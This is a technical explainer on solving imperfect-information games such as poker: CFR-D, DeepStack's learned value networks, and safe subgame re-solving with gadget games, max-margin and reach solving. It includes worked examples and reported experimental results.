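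| Round | Player one's current mixture | Player two's best reply | Root values | Player one's total regrets afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33/33/33 | Rock | 0, 1, −2 | 0.33, 1.33, −1.67 |
| 2 | 20/80/0 | Scissors | 2, −2, 0 | 3.53, 0.53, −0.47 |
| 3 | 87/13/0 | Paper | −1, 0, 2 | 3.40, 1.40, 2.40 |

In the first round, player one's expected utility is −1/3. Paper would have earned 1, so the regret for paper is 4/3. The program therefore chooses paper 80% of the time in the second round, and player two responds with scissors. The current mixture keeps swinging, but the average is already 47/42/11 after three rounds. Because the game has only one equilibrium, the average must approach 40/40/20 over more rounds, while the three average root values approach 0.

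Burch and colleagues prove a bound on each player's average regret over T rounds, which is how much more per round the player could have earned with the best fixed strategy:

average regret ≤ Δ · |I_TR| · √(A/T) + N_S · ε_S

Δ is the difference between the highest and lowest payoffs, |I_TR| is the number of information sets in the trunk, and A is the largest number of actions at any decision. N_S is the number of information sets at the subgame roots, and ε_S bounds how far a player's value at any of these sets falls short of the best possible.

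More rounds reduce the first term but not the second, so inaccurate subgame solutions limit the trunk's accuracy however long the program runs. In weighted rock-paper-scissors with exact subgame solutions, the bound is 4 · √(3/T). This guarantees an average regret of at most 0.01 after 480,000 rounds, although the true regret may fall below that much sooner.

Burch and colleagues saw both sources of error in Leduc hold'em, a small poker game with six cards, two betting rounds and 936 information sets. They put the first betting round in the trunk and ran CFR-D for 500 to 32,000 rounds, with 100 to 12,800 iterations of CFR on each subgame per CFR-D round. Exploitability fell as they solved the subgames more accurately, then levelled off when the remaining error came from the trunk and from the later recomputation of the subgame strategies.

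### The price of repeated solving

CFR needs on the order of 1/ε² iterations to reduce its error to ε. CFR-D needs that many rounds in the trunk and, in each round, that many iterations in every subgame, so the total work grows as 1/ε⁴. Halving the error takes about 16 times as much work, compared with four times for ordinary CFR.

The shape of the value function also slows convergence. CFR+, a faster variant of CFR, often has an error proportional to 1/T in practice, but in Burch's preliminary tests, using it in the trunk of CFR-D gave only the slower rate of 1/√T. Burch attributes this to the trunk strategy having to optimise a function that isn't smooth. In weighted rock-paper-scissors, for example, the optimum is at a sharp peak, and the root values change abruptly whenever player two switches replies.

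In return, CFR-D saves memory. Burch breaks down the storage for two-player limit Texas hold'em, with the trunk ending just before the dealer turns up the fourth public card:

| Part of the calculation | Memory | What happens to it |
|---|---|---|
| Trunk | 5.6 GiB | Kept |
| Root values of all 142,155 subgames, for both players | 2.8 GiB | Kept |
| Working space for one subgame | 6.9 GiB | Reused for the next subgame |

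The total is 15.3 GiB, in line with the earlier estimate. Solving the whole game at once takes 262 TB, even with half as many bytes per number.

To recompute a subgame strategy during play, the program solves a modified subgame called a gadget game. This requires the player's own range, which comes from the trunk strategy, and the opponent's root values, which CFR-D has kept. The player's own root values wouldn't help, for the same reason that knowing rock, paper and scissors were each worth zero didn't help player one choose between them.

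### DeepStack's learned values

Two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, in which players choose the size of their bets, has more than 10¹⁶⁰ decision points, too many to solve every subgame in every round. *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) replaced the subgame solver with a neural network trained to predict the root values.

The network takes the pot size, the public cards and both players' ranges as input. It doesn't need the betting history, because any two histories that lead to the same pot, cards and ranges leave the players with the same game. It outputs a value for every hand either player could hold. When the program has to act, it runs CFR on the next part of the game, and in every iteration it calls the network at the depth limit with that iteration's ranges.

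Moravčík and colleagues trained the network for use after the fourth public card on ten million random poker situations, which took more than 175 years of processor time to solve. They then used this network to help solve another million situations for training a second network, which estimates values after the first three public cards. They generated the ranges at random because CFR produces many strange ranges before it reaches a sensible strategy, and the estimated values have to be reasonably accurate for all of them.

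A player's values, weighted by that player's range, should add up to the value of the subgame, and the two players' totals should sum to zero. The network's raw predictions may not satisfy this, so a final step subtracts half of any discrepancy from each player's values.

If the network's error is less than ε and the program runs T iterations of CFR for each decision, the exploitability of the resulting strategy is less than

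k₁ · ε + k₂/√T

where k₁ and k₂ are constants that depend on the game. The full version of the theorem shows how errors build up during a hand. After the program has recomputed its strategy d times, the exploitability is at most

(d + 1) · k/√T + (2d + 1) · j · ε

for two other constants, k and j. After three recomputations, for example, the bound is 4k/√T + 7jε. The errors add up but don't multiply. Here ε is the total error over the opponent's root information sets, measured against whichever equilibrium of the subgame has values closest to the network's. The network can therefore satisfy the theorem without predicting the values of one particular equilibrium.

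The theorem doesn't cover DeepStack as it actually played. To act within about five seconds, the program considered only folding, calling, two or three sizes of bet, and betting everything, and Moravčík and colleagues acknowledge that this invalidates the guarantee. The evidence for its strength is experimental. Over 44,852 hands against 33 professional players, DeepStack won an estimated 486 thousandths of a big blind (the larger of the two compulsory opening bets) per hand after correction for luck. Professionals consider 50 a sizable margin. A method that had found weaknesses worth more than 3,000 in several earlier programs found none in DeepStack, but it gives only a lower bound on exploitability, so it may have missed some.

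Kovařík and colleagues used a simple network to test the same approach in three very different games. Depth-limited CFR produced strategies with low exploitability only when the network's values were nearly optimal. With a good network, it did about as well as CFR-D, even though they had trained the network on random situations.

Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues built ReBeL, a program that learns from situations that come up when it plays against itself. They compare training on random ranges to learning Go from boards with randomly placed stones, since most of the examples would never occur in a real game. ReBeL beat a top professional at two-player no-limit hold'em while using much less knowledge of poker than earlier programs.

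### Letting the opponent choose how to continue

Brown, Sandholm and Amos take a different approach that doesn't require ranges as inputs. At the depth limit, the opponent chooses one of several complete strategies for the rest of the game, and each choice leads to a different set of values. The opponent must make the same choice at all states they can't tell apart.

In weighted rock-paper-scissors, we could let player two choose between three continuations: always rock, always paper and always scissors. Player one then has to find a mixture that does well against all three, which is 40/40/20. If the only continuation is the equilibrium mixture, player one's three actions are all worth zero again.

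Leaving out an important continuation can produce a strategy that loses badly. Suppose player two may choose only between always playing rock and always playing paper. Player one's best mixture is then 80% paper and 20% scissors, which appears to guarantee an average win of 0.4. In the real game, player two could play scissors and win 1.6 on average.

Brown, Sandholm and Amos prove that the method can recover an equilibrium strategy if the opponent may choose from every strategy worth considering. Poker has far too many such strategies, but a few turn out to be enough. The opponent chooses separately at each information set where the search ends, so ten continuations at 100 such sets give 10¹⁰⁰ combinations.

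One way to create the continuations is to take the opponent's blueprint strategy and make it fold, call or raise more often. If the blueprint were an exact equilibrium, these altered strategies would all do equally well against it, just as every move did against the 40/40/20 mixture. Including them prevents the program from choosing a strategy that works only if the opponent keeps to the original proportions.

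The poker program Modicum uses the method, with ten continuations in the first betting round and four in the second. In tests against two leading earlier programs, it beat Baby Tartanian8 by 6 thousandths of a big blind per hand and Slumbot by 11. A version with only one value for each state lost to Baby Tartanian8 by 10 thousandths and roughly tied with Slumbot.

Modicum needed about 700 hours of processor time to prepare, compared with more than a million for DeepStack. It can also compute the values at the depth limit once and reuse them, while a program like DeepStack has to recompute them every time the ranges change. But Modicum needs a blueprint that is already close to equilibrium, and its searches take longer as the number of continuations grows. A value function over ranges works without a blueprint, so it suits a program that learns a game from scratch better.

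Like DeepStack, the real-time poker solver that Li and Huang published in May 2026 uses a value function over ranges, in which a neural network takes the players' normalised reach probabilities and the public state and returns counterfactual values for CFR. Before the search starts, the solver uses a group of networks to estimate upper and lower limits on each action's value, and removes any action whose upper limit is below another action's lower limit. Li and Huang developed this step in 2025 and found that it could make solving up to 100 times faster.

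Their 2026 work speeds up the repeated evaluation that this kind of value function requires. Each iteration updates the ranges and recomputes the values. A graphics processor evaluates all the states at the depth limit together, while the main processor works on the parts of the tree where hands end. After the first three public cards, a single desktop machine completes an iteration in about 50 milliseconds on a tree with more than a billion histories.

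## How can a subgame be recomputed without giving the opponent a reason to deviate?

Programs recompute part of a strategy for several reasons. CFR-D deletes its subgame strategies to save memory and needs them again during play. A strategy computed on a large computer may have to run on a small one. A blueprint may also be weak in a subgame that a program could solve much more accurately once play reaches it. In each case the program keeps the trunk strategy fixed and changes only the strategy inside the subgame. Burch calls this re-solving because the calculation relies on values from an existing strategy.

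We call the player who recomputes a strategy the re-solver and the other player the opponent. In the formulas, i is still the player whose root values we want to limit. Here that player is the opponent, so π_-i combines the probabilities of the re-solver and chance.

### Treating the opponent's past as fixed

The obvious method, called unsafe re-solving, takes both players' ranges from the blueprint. It starts the subgame with a chance event that selects each root state with its probability under the blueprint, solves the resulting game, and keeps only the re-solver's strategy.

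The re-solver is then minimising a single weighted total:

Σ_I π_i(I) · v*_i(I)

Here v*_i(I) is the highest counterfactual value that the opponent can get at root information set I, and π_i(I) is the opponent's reach probability under the blueprint. One root value can rise as long as a fall in another outweighs it. Schmid compares a subgame strategy that gives the opponent root values of 1 and −1 with one that gives −1 and 2. If the two information sets have weights w and 1 − w, the opponent's weighted totals are 2w − 1 and 2 − 3w, so the first strategy is better for the re-solver when w is below 3/5. But the opponent controls these weights. If the re-solver chooses the first strategy because w is 1/2 under the blueprint, the opponent has a reason to raise w to 1.

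In rock-paper-scissors, this method can return "always rock" even when the blueprint's trunk is exactly right. A slightly inaccurate trunk can be just as harmful. *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (Kubicek et al.) uses a version of matching pennies in which the opponent secretly chooses heads or tails and the re-solver tries to match it. The re-solver wins 1 for matching heads, 2 for matching tails and 0 otherwise. At equilibrium, both players choose heads two thirds of the time, and the re-solver wins 2/3 on average.

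Suppose the opponent chooses heads 68% of the time in the blueprint. Choosing heads then appears to earn the re-solver 0.68 and choosing tails 2 · 0.32 = 0.64, so the unsafe method returns "always heads". If the opponent then chooses tails every time, the re-solver loses the whole value of the game because of an error of little more than one percentage point in the opponent's range.

Schmid notes that the unsafe method causes no such trouble when the opponent has only one root information set, because there is then only one value to minimise. It also causes none when the opponent has made no decisions before the subgame, because they then have no trunk strategy to change.

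Kuhn poker after player one checks is an example, because player two hasn't acted yet and has a reach probability of 1 with every card. Take player one's trunk strategy with α = 1/6, and let c again be the probability of calling a bet with the queen. If player one plays the jack and king correctly, the total of player two's best values is a constant plus

max(−1/4, −c/2) + c/6

The first term is the value of player two's jack, which they can check or bluff with, and the second comes from the king. The total is lowest at c = 1/2, the equilibrium frequency. The unsafe method finds this frequency even if the blueprint never calls with a queen. In that case, the separate limits on player two's root values allowed no change.

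### The safety theorem

When the opponent does have trunk decisions, the re-solver can stay safe by limiting every root value separately. Let v̄_i(I) be the opponent's best-response value at I against the old strategy, which doesn't have to be part of an equilibrium. Burch and colleagues proved that if

v*_i(I) ≤ v̄_i(I) for every opponent root information set I,

then the old trunk strategy combined with the new subgame strategy is no more exploitable than the old strategy was. Their proof is an induction that starts at the subgame and works back to the beginning of the game.

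The first step is to show that the opponent's best value hasn't risen at two kinds of information set. At the subgame's root, the condition ensures this. At trunk information sets from which play can't reach the subgame, the value hasn't changed, because the re-solver's strategy is the same as before, both on the way there and afterwards.

Now take an earlier opponent information set J, and suppose the opponent's best value has not risen at any information set that can come next. The value of an action at J is the sum of the best values at the information sets that can follow it, plus the weighted payoffs of any trunk leaves reached before them. Those payoffs haven't changed and none of the best values has risen, so no action at J is worth more than before, and the best value at J hasn't risen either. Repeating this step back to the start of the game, where the opponent's counterfactual value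 equals their expected utility, shows that the opponent can't earn more against the new strategy than against the old one.

In this argument, the opponent can choose whichever action is best against the new strategy at every J, even if a different action was best before. Unsafe re-solving doesn't account for that change.

The theorem rules out a loss but doesn't promise an improvement. In *Equilibrium Refinements Improve Subgame Solving in Imperfect-Information Games*, Kubíček and colleagues restate it with a lower limit on how much the re-solver gains. In undivided values, the opponent's best payoff falls by at least

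Σ_I π′_i(I) · [v̄_i(I) − v*_i(I)]

where π′_i(I) is the opponent's reach probability under a best response to the new strategy. To see why, suppose the opponent had used the same trunk strategy against the old subgame strategy. They could have earned more by exactly this amount, and their best response to the old strategy earned at least as much as that.

Suppose a Kuhn poker blueprint with α = 1/6 calls a bet with every queen, and the re-solver reduces this to half. The value of player two's king after a check falls from 17/36 to 14/36, while the values of the jack and queen stay the same. Counting only their own actions, player two reaches all three information sets with probability 1, so player one's exploitability falls by 3/36, or 1/12 of a chip per hand.

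The proof also works for several subgames at once, since its first step can include all their roots. A program can therefore re-solve each subgame when play reaches it, without knowing how it would play in the others. It would need to know this if it let root values rise to use up slack, because subgames can share the same slack.

### Building the gadget game

We could enforce the limits by adding them to a linear program. Burch and colleagues instead build them into the rules of a modified game, called a gadget game, so that any method for solving games, including CFR, can find a safe strategy. The gadget game adds two steps before the original subgame.

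The first new step is a chance event. Each root state r has a copy placed just before it, and chance selects that copy with probability

π_-i(r) / k, where k = Σ_r π_-i(r)

Dividing by k makes the probabilities add up to 1. The weights include the re-solver's range and the chance probabilities, but not the opponent's range, so every root state is as likely as it would be if the opponent had played to reach it.

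The opponent then chooses whether to stop or continue. They can't distinguish copies that belong to the same root information set, so they make one choice for each set. If they continue, play moves to r and goes on as in the original subgame.

The payoffs must be multiplied by k to undo the division by k. In the original game, a payoff of u that follows r with certainty adds π_-i(r) · u to the opponent's counterfactual value. In the gadget game, the same payoff becomes k · u and occurs with probability π_-i(r)/k, so it still adds π_-i(r) · u. The opponent's expected utility from continuing at I therefore equals the counterfactual value v_i(I).

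Stopping at I should be worth the constraint value, c_I. Chance leads to I with probability π_-i(I)/k, so the payoff for stopping there is k · c_I / π_-i(I). Apart from the factor k, this is the constraint value in its divided form.

The construction doesn't use the opponent's range, because the choice between stopping and continuing takes its place.

### Why an equilibrium of the gadget game meets every limit

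Against a given strategy of the re-solver, the opponent does best by stopping wherever the constraint value is higher and continuing wherever the subgame is worth more. Their best payoff is

Σ_I max(c_I, v*_i(I))

Suppose the constraint values are the opponent's best-response values against the old strategy. If the re-solver plays the old strategy, then v*_i(I) = c_I for every I, and the opponent's best payoff is Σ_I c_I. No other strategy can make it lower, because the opponent can always stop. The value of the gadget game to the opponent is therefore Σ_I c_I.

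An equilibrium strategy for the re-solver must hold the opponent to this value, which requires v*_i(I) ≤ c_I at every root information set. This is the condition in the safety theorem. A low value at one information set can't make up for a high value at another, because the opponent will stop at the first and continue at the second.

In rock-paper-scissors, player two is the re-solver. Player one's three root states each have weight 1, so k = 3. Chance selects each state with probability 1/3, stopping pays 0, and any win or loss after continuing is 3 instead of 1. Here is how some strategies for player two compare in the two kinds of re-solving:

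| Player two's strategy (rock/paper/scissors) | Player one's root values for rock, paper and scissors | Player one's payoff in the unsafe subgame | Player one's best payoff in the gadget game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even mixture | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 40/30/30 | 0, 0.1, −0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 50/50/0 | −0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 100/0/0 | 0, 1, −1 | 0 | 1 |

In the unsafe subgame, all four strategies look equally good to player two. In the gadget game, player one continues wherever the root value is positive and stops wherever it is negative. The three root values always add up to 0, so unless they are all 0, at least one is positive and player one gains by continuing there. Only the even mixture makes all three 0, so it is player two's only equilibrium strategy in the gadget game.

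In the Coin Toss game, the option to stop corresponds to selling the coin. Player two guesses heads a quarter of the time at equilibrium, so playing on is worth 0.5 to player one with heads and −0.5 with tails. The coin gives each root state a weight of 1/2, so k = 1, and stopping pays player one those same values. Selling the coin also pays these amounts in the original game, so the gadget game is the same as the original. Solving it gives player two the same strategy of guessing heads a quarter of the time.

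Unsafe re-solving leaves out the option to sell. If player one plays on equally often with heads and tails, every guess is a solution, including "always heads", but player one could earn 3/4 against that strategy. The payoff for stopping equals the sale price because, at equilibrium, player one is indifferent between selling and playing on. If selling were more valuable than playing on, the payoff for stopping would be lower than the price.

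Solving the gadget game also produces a strategy for the opponent, but the safety guarantee covers only the re-solver's strategy. To re-solve a subgame for both players, a program has to solve two gadget games, with the roles reversed in the second.

### Recovering an equilibrium in Leduc hold'em

Burch and colleagues tested both methods in Leduc hold'em, again with the first betting round as the trunk. They reported exploitability averaged over the two players' strategies.

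In one experiment, the researchers started with an almost exact equilibrium, exploitable for less than 2.5 · 10⁻¹¹ chips per hand. They recorded the counterfactual value of every hand at the start of each subgame and deleted all the subgame strategies. They then re-solved the subgames with a version of CFR that samples the public cards, and measured the exploitability of the complete strategy.

With the gadget game, the error shrank in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of iterations, so quadrupling the iterations halved the error. With unsafe re-solving, exploitability levelled off at about 0.080 chips per hand because the method was converging to a solution of the wrong game.

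Ganzfried and Sandholm developed this unsafe method, which also excludes dominated strategies (those that are never better than some alternative and sometimes worse). Excluding them didn't solve the problem. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, no move is dominated, so "always rock" would still be allowed.

Re-solving took between 1 millisecond for 100 iterations and 25 seconds for 6.4 million. The safe method, which uses the gadget game, was only about a tenth of a percent slower than the unsafe one.

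### Improving a flawed strategy

A second experiment started with a strategy that had room for improvement. Researchers often make large games manageable by solving an abstraction, a simplified version in which players can't distinguish some of their hands. The abstraction here hid some information about the public card, which the dealer turns up after the first betting round. A player holding a jack couldn't tell whether the public card was a queen or a king, and a player holding a king couldn't tell whether it was a jack or a queen.

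Players could still work out their chances against a random hand, but an opponent's hand isn't random after a round of betting, and the public card affects which hands the opponent is likely to hold. A player with a jack needs this information to judge whether a bluff will succeed. The equilibrium that Burch and colleagues took from the abstraction was exploitable for 0.382 chips per hand in the full game.

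They kept its trunk strategy and re-solved the subgames with full information about the cards. For the constraint values, they computed a best response to the original strategy in the full game. The results were:

| Strategy | Exploitability (chips per hand) |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.382 |
| Gadget game, within 200 iterations | 0.33 |
| Gadget game, after 2,000 iterations | 0.23 to 0.29 |
| Unsafe re-solving, after 6,250 iterations | 0.39 |

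Even 200 iterations, which solve the gadget game only roughly, reduced exploitability by about 14%. After 2,000 iterations, the reduction kept varying between 24% and 40% because the gadget game has many equilibria. All of them keep the opponent's values within the limits, but some reduce those values further than others. Burch and colleagues consider it a coincidence that the unsafe method's result was so close to the original exploitability, since that method can do better or much worse in other cases.

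Unsafe re-solving did slightly better than the gadget game in direct play against the original strategy, winning 0.032 chips per hand compared with 0.028. The original strategy is the ideal opponent for the unsafe method because it reaches the subgames with the ranges that the method assumes. When Burch replaced this opponent with a best response to the original strategy, which plays the trunk differently, the gadget game did better by about 0.2 chips per hand.

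The possible loss from unsafe re-solving was therefore about 50 times as large as the gain. Burch and colleagues still recommend considering unsafe re-solving if the re-solver has reliable information about the opponent's trunk strategy. A poker program might have that information if it has records of many thousands of hands against the same fixed opponent, but it would not have it against a stranger or an opponent who adapts.

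The quality of the blueprint also affects how well unsafe re-solving works. Kubíček and colleagues tested it in Leduc hold'em, Goofspiel (a bidding card game) and liar's dice, using blueprints that ranged from random strategies to well-trained ones. It did well when the blueprint was poor, but its performance worsened as the blueprint improved. This is plausibly because a poor blueprint contains large mistakes within the subgame, which almost any sensible calculation will correct. Near equilibrium, players are often almost indifferent between their actions, so a small error in a range can turn a careful mixture of actions into a single predictable one, as it did in the matching game.

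### When the values and the solution are approximate

In practice, the constraint values are slightly wrong and the program stops before it has solved the gadget game exactly. Burch and colleagues proved that re-solving a subgame then increases exploitability by at most

(N − 1) · ε_S + ε_R

N is the number of opponent root information sets. (The main text of their paper counts both players' sets, but the proof needs only the opponent's, and Burch's thesis states it that way.)

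The term ε_S bounds the error in the constraint values. The theorem assumes that these values come from an approximate equilibrium, in which the opponent's strategy may not be a perfect response, so the recorded value at each root information set can be lower than the opponent's best-response value by up to ε_S. The term ε_R is the exploitability of the new strategy within the gadget game, which measures how far the program is from solving that game.

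Suppose there are six root information sets, ε_S is 0.001 and ε_R is 0.002. In the worst case, the new strategy lowers the opponent's value by 0.001 at five of the sets and raises it at the sixth. In the gadget game, the five reductions can offset an increase of 0.005, and the unfinished solution allows another 0.002. In the full game, the opponent can avoid those five sets and steer play towards the sixth, gaining up to 0.007.

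Each reduction counts for at most ε_S because the opponent can stop and take the recorded value, so lowering a root value below it doesn't improve the re-solver's result in the gadget game. The factor is N − 1 rather than N because the opponent can gain only if at least one root value goes up. If the constraint values are exact best-response values, the first term is zero and only ε_R remains.

Texas hold'em has 1,326 possible hands, so the factor N − 1 is large, but the first term of the bound can still be small because ε_S is an error in undivided values, which include the probability of being dealt each hand. If the value of every hand is wrong by at most 0.01 chips once the player holds it, ε_S is at most 0.01/1,326, and the first term is less than 0.01.

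The bound also explains the first Leduc experiment. The recorded values came from an almost exact equilibrium, so ε_S was close to zero and nearly all the error was ε_R, which shrinks in proportion to 1/√T under CFR.

### Sampling the gadget game instead of building it

CFR normally stores numbers for every action at every information set, so a program has to write out the whole gadget game before solving it. Some subgames are too large for this. In August 2026, Kubicek and colleagues removed the requirement by training a neural network on sampled play.

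Their blueprint is a network that learned by policy gradients, a method that adjusts the probabilities of actions according to how well they turn out. Another part of the system, the critic, estimates counterfactual values. To re-solve a subgame, the program copies the blueprint and repeats these steps until it runs out of time:

1. It samples a root state with a probability proportional to the reach probabilities of the re-solver and chance.
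2. It plays from there to the end of the game using the current strategy, and estimates what continuing is worth to the opponent.
3. It asks the critic what the opponent would get at that root information set if both players followed the blueprint, and uses the answer as the value of stopping.
4. It updates a small temporary network that holds the opponent's probabilities of stopping and continuing.
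5. It updates the copied strategy, scaling the size of the change by the probability of continuing.

Because of the scaling in the last step, root states where the opponent would rather stop have little effect on the re-solver's training, just as they have little effect on its payoff in an ordinary gadget game. A network can represent the choice between stopping and continuing even when there are too many root information sets to list.

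The root states come from a separate model that generates sequences of actions consistent with the public information. It learns from ordinary games, in which the opponent's choices affect how often each state occurs. To remove this influence, the training procedure divides each example's weight by the opponent's probability of reaching the state. The resulting weights, π_-i, are the same as those in the gadget game's opening chance event.

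The safety theorem's guarantee does not carry over unchanged to this method, because the theorem requires the opponent's best-response values, while the critic estimates what the opponent gets by following the blueprint, which may be less. Kubicek and colleagues chose the blueprint value because earlier programs had performed better with it. The guarantee also applies only if training reaches an equilibrium of the gadget game, and both the critic and the sampling add noise.

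The method was tested on rock-paper-scissors and the matching game, using blueprints whose exploitability was already below 0.02. Exploitability rose at first, because the temporary network starts with random probabilities and has to learn when the opponent would stop. It then settled slightly above the blueprint's level.

Unsafe re-solving became steadily more exploitable in the same test, unless a penalty kept the new strategy close to the blueprint. Kubicek and colleagues prove a limit on the damage when a program uses such a penalty to re-solve a whole game. If the blueprint's exploitability is ε, the penalty has strength η and no payoff is larger than R, the new exploitability is at most

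ε + R · √(4ε/η)

A blueprint close to equilibrium therefore can't get much worse if the penalty is strong enough. But the limit on how much worse it can get may be loose. It is about 0.65 with ε = 0.02, R = 1 and η = 0.2, the penalty strength used in the experiments. The limit also doesn't carry over to the full game when the program re-solves only a subgame, because the opponent can still change their trunk strategy.

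The researchers could measure exploitability exactly in small versions of Goofspiel, Leduc hold'em and Battleship. They re-solved every subgame, with up to 10 seconds of training per decision. The sampled gadget game improved weak blueprints more than the other methods, but it made the strongest blueprints in Goofspiel and Leduc slightly more exploitable. They suspect that training had not converged in the earlier subgames and that the errors accumulated, because each later re-solve starts from the strategy the previous one produced.

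In larger versions of Battleship, programs that re-solved during play won more than 80% of games against a blueprint given the same extra time for general training. Unsafe re-solving often did better than the gadget game in these matches. This may be because scaling the updates by the probability of continuing slows the re-solver's learning when time is short. The opponents were also trained in the same way as the re-solver's own blueprint, so they probably reached the subgames with much the same ranges that the unsafe method assumed.

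## Which of the permitted strategies should be chosen?

A strategy that keeps every root value within its limit is safe, but it may be no better than the strategy it replaces. *Solving Endgames in Large Imperfect-Information Games such as Poker* (Ha, 2016) formulates re-solving as a linear program that maximises the constant 0 subject to these limits. Every strategy that meets the limits is therefore a solution, including the old one.

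The version of matching pennies with a forfeit, from Kubíček and colleagues, shows how much this leaves open. Player one, the re-solver, wins 1 by matching player two's hidden choice and loses 1 by forfeiting. The blueprint that forfeits half the time and otherwise chooses heads permits any strategy that forfeits no more often than it chooses heads. Here are four:

| Player one's strategy (forfeit/heads/tails) | Player two's root values for heads and tails | Distance below the limits | Exploitability |
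|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint, 0.5/0.5/0 | 0, 0.5 | 0, 0 | 1 |
| Always heads, 0/1/0 | −1, 0 | 1, 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0/0.75/0.25 | −0.75, −0.25 | 0.75, 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Equilibrium, 0/0.5/0.5 | −0.5, −0.5 | 0.5, 1 | 0 |

The exploitability is player two's higher root value minus −0.5, the value of the game to player two.

All four are equilibrium strategies for player one in the re-solving gadget game. Player two can do no better in that game than stop and collect the limits. Once player two stops, player one's plan for the subgame doesn't affect either player's payoff, but player two can't stop in the full game.

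### Making the smallest margin as large as possible

Moravcik, Schmid and colleagues (2016), in *Refining Subgames in Large Imperfect Information Games*, proposed a way to choose. The margin at a root information set is the distance by which the new strategy pushes the opponent's value below its limit:

M(I) = v̄_i(I) − v*_i(I)

Their method, max-margin, selects the strategy whose smallest margin is largest. It adds one variable, m, to Ha's linear program. The constraints become v*_i(I) + m ≤ v̄_i(I), and the program maximises m instead of 0.

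Ha, a co-author of the method, also describes a gadget game that has the same solutions:

1. The opponent picks one root information set I to start from.
2. Chance picks a state h in I with probability π_-i(h)/π_-i(I).
3. Play continues as in the subgame, but a payoff of u to the opponent becomes π_-i(I) · u − v̄_i(I).

Starting at I is then worth v*_i(I) − v̄_i(I) to the opponent, which is the negative of the margin. The opponent picks the set with the smallest margin, so the re-solver has to raise that margin.

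In the forfeit game, player one should never forfeit. The margins are then h for heads and t + 0.5 for tails, where h and t are player one's probabilities of choosing heads and tails. The two margins are equal at h = 0.75, which is the third strategy in the table.

Dividing the values by π_-i(I) makes no difference in the re-solving gadget, which compares each value only with its own limit, because both are rescaled together. It can matter in max-margin, which compares margins across information sets, because dividing each margin by its own π_-i(I) can change which is smallest. Ha's payoffs use undivided values, while Brown and Sandholm's version of the gadget in *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* uses divided ones.

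Max-margin has a stronger guarantee than re-solving. The previous section showed that the opponent's best payoff falls by at least the sum of the margins, each weighted by the probability π′_i(I) that a best response to the new strategy reaches I. If some best response enters the subgame, so does one that doesn't randomise, and it has π′_i(I) = 1 at one or more root information sets. In that case, if no margin is negative, exploitability falls by at least the smallest margin. In the forfeit game, the margin is 0.75 and exploitability falls by exactly that amount, from 1 to 0.25.

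The same formula shows why the smallest margin is the wrong target in this game. "Always tails" is one of player two's best responses to the equilibrium mixture, and the margin for tails is 1, so exploitability falls by 1. The margin for heads is only 0.5, but player two gains nothing by choosing heads.

Ha reports a test with Nyx, a program that came second in a category of the 2014 Annual Computer Poker Competition. The program re-solved about 2,000 subgames in the last betting round of no-limit hold'em. The smallest margin, in thousandths of a big blind per hand, averaged −518.5 with unsafe re-solving, 8.79 with the re-solving gadget and 101.49 with max-margin. The large negative average suggests that unsafe re-solving is risky. The results are weaker evidence for choosing max-margin over the gadget, because the test measured the smallest margin, which max-margin is designed to maximise,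 and didn't measure exploitability.

Burch tried the max-margin gadget in the Leduc hold'em experiment with the abstract strategy, and it made no difference. If the opponent's value at even one root information set is already as low as it can go, the smallest margin can't exceed 0, and maximizing it doesn't reward improvements at the other information sets.

Kuhn poker has the same problem. With the α = 1/6 blueprint that calls a bet with every queen, the margin for player two's jack is 0 for every calling frequency c from 1/2, the correct frequency, to 1, the blueprint's. Max-margin therefore can't distinguish the two. The sum of the margins can, because the king's margin is (1 − c)/6, which is larger at 1/2 than at 1. Ha suggests a weighted sum of margins for future work.

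### Spending the slack

Max-margin and re-solving don't account for what the opponent could have done instead of entering the subgame. Brown and Sandholm's reach subgame solving includes these alternatives by adding the opponent's slack to the limits.

Their example is Coin Toss with a poor blueprint for player two, who guesses heads half the time, guesses tails a quarter of the time and forfeits a quarter of the time. A forfeit gives player one a payoff of 1. Playing on is therefore worth 0 to player one when the coin lands heads and 0.5 when it lands tails. Player one does best by selling the coin on heads and playing on with tails, which earns 0.5 on average, although the value of the game is 0.

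Max-margin removes the forfeits and guesses heads with probability 5/8, which makes both margins 1/4. The margin for heads is unnecessary, because selling with heads is worth 0.5 and player one would do that anyway instead of playing on.

Reach subgame solving raises the limit for heads by the slack, from 0 to 0.5. The limit for tails stays at 0.5, since playing on was already player one's better option there. If we maximise the smallest margin, player two guesses heads with probability 1/2. This is an improvement, but the best probability is 1/4. The limit for tails is still far too high, because it comes from a blueprint in which player two loses a lot when the coin lands tails.

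Burch describes another source of limits that are safe if the rest of the strategy stays fixed, which is the opponent's best value from staying out of the subgame. In Coin Toss these limits are the selling prices. DeepStack uses the opponent's best value over all actions, including the one that enters the subgame. These limits are less ambitious, but the program needs only one number for each of the opponent's information sets, and it can use that number even when the opponent bets an amount it had not considered. The table compares these choices, assuming that player two no longer forfeits:

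| Source of the limits | Limit for heads | Limit for tails | Permitted probabilities of guessing heads | Max-margin choice | Player one's best payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of playing on against the blueprint | 0 | 0.5 | 1/2 to 3/4 | 5/8 | 3/8 |
| The same plus slack, or DeepStack's rule | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1/4 to 3/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Value of selling | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1/4 only | 1/4 | 0 |

The last row works so well because a sale ends the game, so re-solving elsewhere can't change its price. Brown and Sandholm count slack only against alternatives of this kind, which gives a lower limit on the true slack. They also divide the slack among the subgames that share it. They prove that, with both precautions, every margin guaranteed by their version of max-margin is at least as large as in the original.

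### Limits taken from self-play

If the blueprint is weak, the opponent's best-response values against it are high, and a re-solved strategy can stay within limits based on those values without improving much. Burch tried using self-play values instead, which are what the opponent gets when both players follow the blueprint. In the Leduc experiment, re-solving reduced exploitability from the blueprint's 0.382 chips per game to 0.288 with best-response values and 0.143 with self-play values.

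Self-play values can be too low for any strategy to satisfy, and the safety theorem then no longer applies. Burch proves that the damage is limited. Suppose no limit c_I is above the best-response value v̄_i(I), and the shortfalls add up to ε:

Σ_I [v̄_i(I) − c_I] = ε

Then re-solving with the limits c_I raises exploitability by at most ε.

The proof uses the old strategy as a benchmark. If the re-solver plays it in the gadget game, the opponent gets at most Σ_I v̄_i(I), which is ε + Σ_I c_I. An equilibrium strategy for the re-solver must do at least as well, so

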